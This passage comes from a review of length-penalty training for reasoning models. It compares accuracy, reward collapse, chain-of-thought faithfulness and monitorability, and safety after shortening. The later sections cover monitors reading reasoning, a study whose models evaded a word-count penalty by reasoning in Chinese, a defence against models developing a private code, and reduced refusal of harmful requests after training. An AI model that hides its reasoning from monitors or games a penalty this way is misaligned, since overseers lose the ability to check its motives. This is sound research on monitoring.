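4. Repeat from that checkpoint with a limit of 3,000 tokens, then 2,000.

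Since the rule picks the shortest answers within the permitted loss, it accepts some loss of accuracy by design. Hou and colleagues trained three models on 2,470 AIME and AMC problems and tested them on four mathematics benchmarks, allowing up to 32,768 tokens per answer. R1-Distill-1.5B is the model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, and DeepScaleR is the same model after reinforcement learning. The results after all three stages were:

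| Model | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 56.8% → 57.4% | 10,355 → 3,574 | 29.4% → 27.1% |
| DeepScaleR | 65.7% → 63.2% | 5,914 → 3,370 | 40.3% → 36.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% → 82.4% | 8,763 → 4,494 | 78.8% → 72.5% |

The paper's text reports a 2% loss for DeepScaleR and QwQ, but its table shows losses of 2.5 and 3.2 points. All three models lost accuracy on the AIME, including R1-Distill, whose average rose.

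Staging helped the two small models. DeepScaleR reached only 61.7% when trained directly with the 2,000-token limit, with answers about as long on average as the staged version's. For R1-Distill, staging made answers about 1,100 tokens shorter on average and slightly more accurate. Staging did not improve QwQ's accuracy. The staged models had three rounds of training instead of one, which may account for part of the benefit.

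### Why R1-Distill lost nothing on average

R1-Distill learned by imitating R1's answers, without reinforcement learning of its own. ThinkPrune still rewards correct answers, so it could improve R1-Distill's problem-solving while shortening its answers. DeepScaleR had already made most of those gains, so it had less improvement to offset the accuracy lost by shortening. For this reason, Hou and colleagues call R1-Distill "unsaturated" and DeepScaleR "saturated".

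If this explanation is right, shortening probably reduced R1-Distill's accuracy too, but the gains from training hid the loss. Measuring that loss would require training R1-Distill on the same problems without a tight limit, and ThinkPrune doesn't report a comparison like this. O1-Pruner doesn't either. The table suggests that it's better to finish ordinary reinforcement learning before shortening. The shortened DeepScaleR was 5.8 points more accurate than the shortened R1-Distill, and its answers were slightly shorter.

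### QwQ's threshold

Hou and colleagues tested QwQ on the 2024 AIME every 20 training steps. They found that its average answer could shrink from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little change in accuracy, but that shortening answers past a threshold made accuracy drop sharply.

The staged results show the same pattern. The first stage cut the average AIME answer from 13,822 tokens to 8,787 and lowered the score by 2.5 points. The next two stages cut only another 1,156 tokens but lowered the score by 3.8 points, which is more than six times as much per token saved. These results come from one model on one 30-question exam, and different training settings might change where the losses become steep. But a developer who looked only at the first stage would badly underestimate how much accuracy further cuts would lose.

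### What ThinkPrune removes

To see which parts of the reasoning disappeared, Hou and colleagues counted words and phrases per 1,000 tokens in R1-Distill's answers to MATH500. Phrases expressing hesitation and self-correction became much rarer and phrases about checking slightly rarer, while those used for computation and core reasoning became a little more common. They also had GPT-4o label the steps in each answer. The model spent fewer steps on presenting the final answer, reassessing the solution and exploring alternatives, and a larger share on applying known theorems and simplifying expressions.

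Hou and colleagues describe the steps that shrank as relatively redundant. Many probably were, but they acknowledge that skipping checks may slightly reduce accuracy. MATH500 is also much easier than the AIME, so the counts don't show whether the model kept its checks on harder problems, where they matter most.

### Why answers still exceed the limit

After training with a final limit of 2,000 tokens, the three models averaged between 5,301 and 7,631 tokens on the AIME. Hou and colleagues take this as evidence that the models can still reason in depth about hard problems.

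A simpler explanation is that the reward never trained the models to stop at 2,000 tokens on such problems. A model learns only from problems it sometimes solves within the limit, and from those it seems to learn to write more tersely in general. R1-Distill's answers shrank by 65% on MATH500 and 64% on the AIME, although its AIME answers were nearly three times as long before training. At test time, the model can use up to 32,768 tokens, so even a terser answer to a hard problem can be several times the 2,000-token training limit.

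A model that writes past its training limit may still be unable to make full use of a large budget. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a 4,000-token cap and no reward for unfinished answers. On the AIME, the trained model beat the original by 34.8 points when both had 4,000 tokens, but trailed it by 30.2 points when both had 64,000. ThinkPrune's losses were much smaller, perhaps because its checkpoint rule rejects versions that fall too far below the original model.

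### Token budgets in released models

The South Korean company NAVER used both L1 rewards to train the reasoning model described in *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025). It trained the model for about 300 steps with the exact-length reward, then for about 100 with the maximum-length reward to shorten its reasoning further where possible. NAVER chose the token budget N from five fixed values between 1,024 and 16,384, so that the model would learn length control faster than with L1's random budgets.

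*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model built on QwQ-32B. Its developers trained it with the exact-length reward, using L1's α of 0.0003 and a few fixed targets, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. Keeping α the same while raising the targets makes padding more attractive. With a target of 6,000 tokens, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens gets a reward of −0.2, while a wrong answer of exactly 6,000 tokens gets 0. Longer targets probably need a smaller α.

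Moonshot's budgets are closer to ThinkPrune's. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) sets a maximum length for each type of task during reinforcement learning, then truncates and penalizes answers that exceed it. Moonshot argues that outside reasoning tasks, the benefits of longer answers often don't justify the extra tokens. Moonshot says the limits made the model significantly more token-efficient.

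Toggle, Moonshot's method for K2.5, sets a separate limit for each problem. This avoids the problem with ThinkPrune's single limit, which is higher than easy problems need but too low to solve hard ones. Moonshot designed Toggle to prevent the kind of loss seen in Qwen3.5-4B. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* found far fewer repeated checks and mechanical calculations in K2 Thinking's chain of thought when Moonshot tried Toggle on it.

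## What shortening costs in accuracy, safety and usable reasoning

When ThinkPrune shortened QwQ's answers, accuracy held steady up to a point and then dropped sharply. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) looked for the best length more systematically. They trained three small models repeatedly, varying the type and strength of the length penalty. They tested three penalties on R1-Distill-1.5B, including Arora and Zanette's. On Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base they tested only one, which penalizes each token more heavily on problems that the model usually solves.

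In many of these tests, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base scored highest on the 2024 AIME, 24.7%, when its answers averaged about 6,600 tokens. Without a penalty, it averaged more than 12,000 tokens and scored 19.5%. On the 2025 AIME, its accuracy kept rising with length, from 13.3% to 21.5%. Nohara and colleagues suggest that the 2025 exam is harder, so even the longest answers were still shorter than the best length. Developers therefore can't rely on one best length for a model, since it can differ between two editions of the same exam.

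The long answers did worse because they varied more from sample to sample. For each problem, Nohara and colleagues identified the model's most common final answer across many samples. That answer was right more often as length grew, even where the accuracy of individual answers was flat or falling. A medium length may therefore be best when using a single answer, but a majority vote over many answers can benefit from longer ones.

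Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, tracked how the trade changes during training. Within each group of sampled answers, they measured the correlation between length and correctness. It started out negative, meaning that shorter answers were more often right, and moved towards zero as the penalty took effect. So a length penalty favors correct answers at first, but gradually stops doing so. (Wang and colleagues treat a negative correlation as proof of overthinking. As with O1-Pruner's length test, some of it may come from failed attempts that run long.)

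They also compared several ways of training Qwen3-8B, with averages over seven mathematics tests:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 9,250 | 64.4% | 95.7% |
| Correctness reward only | 70.6% | 5,998 | 66.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-style penalty | 64.4% | 3,967 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 71.7% | 5,133 | 67.5% | 96.1% |

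Training on correctness alone raised accuracy and cut length by 35%, which accounted for most of the shortening. The O1-Pruner and ThinkPrune papers lack this comparison. The Kimi-style penalty removed another 2,000 tokens but lowered accuracy by 6 points on average and 12 on the AIME. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by barely more than a point, so a developer who tested only on easy problems would miss most of the loss. Wang and colleagues' own method further reinforces the shortest correct answer in each group without changing the rewards. It had the highest accuracy but shortened answers much less than the Kimi-style penalty.

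Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Token Length* that a model trained with a token penalty may, late in training, drop its reasoning and write only the final answer. They instead penalize paragraphs, by 0.01 for each one beyond the fewest in any correct answer in the group. Their models first dropped redundant paragraphs, then started merging the rest, which also reduced the penalty, so they stop training once answers stop getting shorter.

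### Faults in the training algorithm

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that the training algorithm causes most of the lost accuracy. They used ThinkPrune's kind of reward with a limit of 4,000 tokens and made three changes to GRPO:

- **Normalization.** Truncation makes rewards noisier, because many answers that were on their way to being right suddenly earn 0. Liu and colleagues still subtract the group's mean but divide by the spread over the whole batch. On the 2024 AIME this gave about 3 points more than standard GRPO at a similar length.
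- **Clipping.** GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and a token past the limit drops out of the update. Only about 1% of tokens did so, but they were often words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning. Liu and colleagues raised the upper limit so that training could still reinforce these words.
- **Sampling.** At the start, all 16 answers earned 0 on nearly half the problems. Later, all 16 earned 1 on about 40% of them. Liu and colleagues discard both kinds of problem and draw replacements. Without this change, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half of what the limit allowed.

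With truncation, discarding problems that the model always solves loses little, because every answer to such a problem gets the same reward. The benefit of discarding them probably comes mainly from filling the batch with problems that provide a training signal.

With all three changes, R1-Distill-7B's average answer length fell from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens, and accuracy rose slightly on all five mathematics tests. The 1.5-billion-parameter version's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 29.8% to 34.4%, while the ThinkPrune version lost about 2 points on the same test.

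Liu and colleagues then combined their recipe with other length rewards, including L1-Max. None was more accurate than truncation at the same length. They only moved the model along the accuracy-length frontier, the best accuracy reached at each average length. Truncation also took the least compute to train with, because generation stops at the limit, whereas the other rewards can only be computed from complete answers.

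These results come from R1-Distill models, which still had room to improve. On the stronger Nemotron-8B, the recipe cut length by about 55% but lowered the 2024 AIME score from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues blame the public training data, which they consider too easy for such a model. It could equally be that the stronger model had fewer gains left to offset the accuracy lost to shortening, as with ThinkPrune. Liu and colleagues recovered the loss by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, multiplied by 0.7, to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% and kept a 46% reduction in length.

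### Penalties on wrong answers

A more severe failure is reward collapse, in which answers become too short to reason in and accuracy falls and stays down. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, attribute it mainly to length penalties on wrong answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, such a penalty lets GRPO magnify small differences in length, as it does when every answer is right. In their experiments training Qwen3-1.7B with a range of rewards, all eight methods that they class as applying a continuous length signal to wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the six others.

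The paper's own formulas don't fit this explanation. In the main experiment, a correct answer earns a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity, and a wrong answer loses

β × (1 − length ÷ maximum length)

This penalty is largest for the shortest wrong answers, so it encourages longer wrong answers. The paper gives formulas for six of the eight collapsed methods, and only one of the six penalizes wrong answers more for being long. Another gives every wrong answer −1, whatever its length. The formulas may contain misprints, but as they stand, all six have a reward that keeps rising as correct answers get shorter.

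The version with β = 0 also has that feature, and it collapsed in one of two runs. The stable run ended at 84.4% on MATH500 with 2,255 tokens, and the collapsed run ended at 59.6% with 591. Constant pressure on correct answers therefore seems at least as likely to cause the collapse as the penalty on wrong ones.

Lee and colleagues' method addresses both problems. It neither rewards nor penalizes the length of wrong answers, starts with a very small brevity bonus for correct ones, and increases the bonus only while accuracy holds. On MATH500, it cut length by 62% and scored 88.4%, compared with 88.8% for the original model. But on the hardest of the five difficulty levels, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

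The Kimi formula does penalize long wrong answers, so by Lee and colleagues' theory it should be prone to collapse, but they did not test it. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the formula, the model lost accuracy but did not collapse, and it still scored 91.8% on MATH500. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models with the Kimi penalty under GRPO. Answers to MATH500 shrank by 71–84%, and accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original. They selected checkpoints by their AIME scores, so they could have missed a collapse later in training. Still, penalizing long wrong answers evidently doesn't always cause collapse.

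### Equal pressure on easy and hard problems

Peng and colleagues reduce the pressure to shorten answers on hard problems. They compare each correct answer's length only with those of the other correct answers in its group, then multiply the length pressure by the share of answers that are correct. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the pressure is a quarter of what it would be if all 16 were.

They tested the scaling separately on R1-Distill-1.5B:

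| Training | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 4,662 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| Equal pressure | 86.3% | 3,044 | 21.9% | 8,992 |
| Pressure scaled by difficulty | 86.2% | 3,248 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

Scaling raised the AIME score by 4.6 points, used a few hundred more tokens, and made no difference to accuracy on MATH500. The true AIME gain may be smaller. When Peng and colleagues varied the penalty's strength in a separate test, apparently on the same model, AIME scores ranged only from 23.1% to 24.9%. Their method lowered the AIME score of DeepScaleR, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, from 31.1% to 29.8%.

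Their plain per-token penalty had instead done the most harm on the easiest test, perhaps because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The new method omits that division, and equal pressure does its harm on the hard problems, as their theory predicts.

Liu and colleagues tried a simpler adjustment, lowering the limit to 2,000 tokens for problems the model solved at least half the time. This shortened R1-Distill-7B's answers by a further 10%, but its AIME 2024 score fell from 55.6% to 53.9%.

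### Whether shortened reasoning still explains the answer

Developers and users also read chains of thought to understand a model's decisions and catch its bad behavior. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether shortening makes this harder. They trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B with ThinkPrune, L1 and the Kimi penalty, using the same algorithm and the same 2,223 competition problems. They then measured two properties.

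Faithfulness is how much the chain of thought helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Other language models saw one question and the model's answer, such as whether a patient has diabetes, and predicted its answer for a similar patient. They did this with and without the chain of thought. The score is

(accuracy with it − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

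The original Qwen3-8B's chain of thought raised the observers' accuracy from 68.3% to 77.8%, a gain of 9.5 points out of a possible 31.7, or 29.8%.

Monitorability is whether a reader of the chain of thought can tell that something in the prompt changed the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added hints to prompts, such as a hint of the user's political views or a line saying that most colleagues favor a certain wrong diagnosis. Another model then read only the chain of thought and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes false alarms as well as misses.

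Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training:

| Training | Qwen3-8B faithfulness | Qwen3-8B MATH500 | Qwen3-4B faithfulness | Qwen3-4B MATH500 | Olmo3-7B faithfulness | Olmo3-7B MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 92% | 32.7% | 89% | 38.4% | 92% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6% | 91% | 29.0% | 93% | 38.5% | 93% |
| Kimi penalty | 33.1% | 91% | 23.0% | 90% | 29.7% | 90% |
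| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6% | 68% | 24.6% | 69% | 21.5% | 68% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4% | 70% | 24.3% | 75% | 21.3% | 71% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 87% | 26.4% | 87% | 20.3% | 67% |

ThinkPrune did the least harm, perhaps because it does not push the model to shorten answers already within the limit. L1 did the most harm, but its training on Olmo3-7B clearly failed. When asked for 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens on MATH500, the model wrote 1,231, 1,292 and 1,422. These results are therefore weak evidence of what a working version of L1 would do.

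Faithfulness fell mainly because the trained models answered the same question less consistently, and no explanation could make those answers predictable. Changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). For instance, the original Olmo3-7B based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on glucose level. After L1 training, it still named glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer reliably followed glucose level. Its faithfulness on that task fell from 76.7% to 11.8% at the 1,000-token budget.

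Monitorability held up better. With hints about the user's views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even when its chain of thought was up to 70% shorter. With the misleading medical hints, most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but training with L1 at 512 tokens lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models. Qwen3-4B's score, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Some of these answers didn't mention the hint, and others mentioned it only as agreeing with a conclusion the model presented as its own.

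The loss depended on how much training had shortened the chain of thought relative to the original, rather than on its final length. Olmo3-7B at L1's 512-token setting produced more text than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 against Qwen3-8B's 0.83.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compare these findings with two earlier studies, each of a single penalty. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted in 2026 that length penalties reduce monitorability, and confirmed this on toy tasks. The new results limit that claim to heavy shortening. MacDermott and colleagues found in 2025 that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although their models learned to get around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. None of the new tests involves an AI agent carrying out a long task, where a hidden motive could do more damage, because the models were too weak for the available tests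 of that kind.

### Restoring what shortening removed

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to use further training to repair a model trained to shorten its reasoning. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, with a length penalty on correct answers. A language model then rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for how completely and legibly it set out the reasoning behind the answer. On GPQA Diamond, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

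The fix rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the answer that follows it. For each answer, the algorithm compares the answer's probability given its own chain of thought with its average probability given all the chains of thought sampled for that question. If the answer is equally likely after any of them, its own chain of thought carries no specific information about it and earns no reward. A second term discourages the model from developing a private code by penalizing changes in what it answers after a given chain of thought.

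This reversed only part of the loss:

| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Recovery was best on science questions, which were the subject of the repair training, and worst on competition mathematics. Anwar and colleagues rate whether the reasoning is complete, while Lewis-Lim and colleagues test whether the reasoning reveals one specific influence on the answer. The two results are compatible because a shortened chain of thought can leave out steps and still mention the hint that decided the answer.

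### Safety after shortening

*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared released models that write shorter answers with the original models. Two of the methods, L1 and O1-Pruner, use length-based training, although the paper classifies L1 as distillation and O1-Pruner as pruning. The others include asking the model to be concise, deleting less important tokens, and training on preferences for shorter, better answers.

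Both length-based methods made models less safe on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The exact-length version of L1 lowered Qwen3-8B's share of safe responses from 68.8% to 58.8%, and O1-Pruner lowered QwQ-32B-Preview's from 64.2% to 54.2%. L1 also raised Qwen3-8B's completion of harmful multi-step tasks from 55.5% to 61.7%. However, both models improved on multilingual questions and on recognizing when a text doesn't contain the answer. L1 barely changed the already poor safety (21.5%) of the much smaller DeepScaleR, but lowered its score on recognizing missing answers from 51.0% to 34.6%.

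The further training, rather than the shorter reasoning, may have made the models less safe. L1 shortened Qwen3-8B's responses to the harmful requests by 19%, from 682 tokens to 553, and lowered safety by 10 points. Deleting tokens shortened them further, to 500, but lowered safety by only 3.5 points. Zeng and colleagues suggest that further training may partly overwrite what a model learned about refusing, or that a shorter chain of thought leaves less room to consider harm. L1 and O1-Pruner both train on mathematics, with no harmful requests to refuse, so training on correctness alone might do similar damage, but Zeng and colleagues had no model trained that way for comparison.
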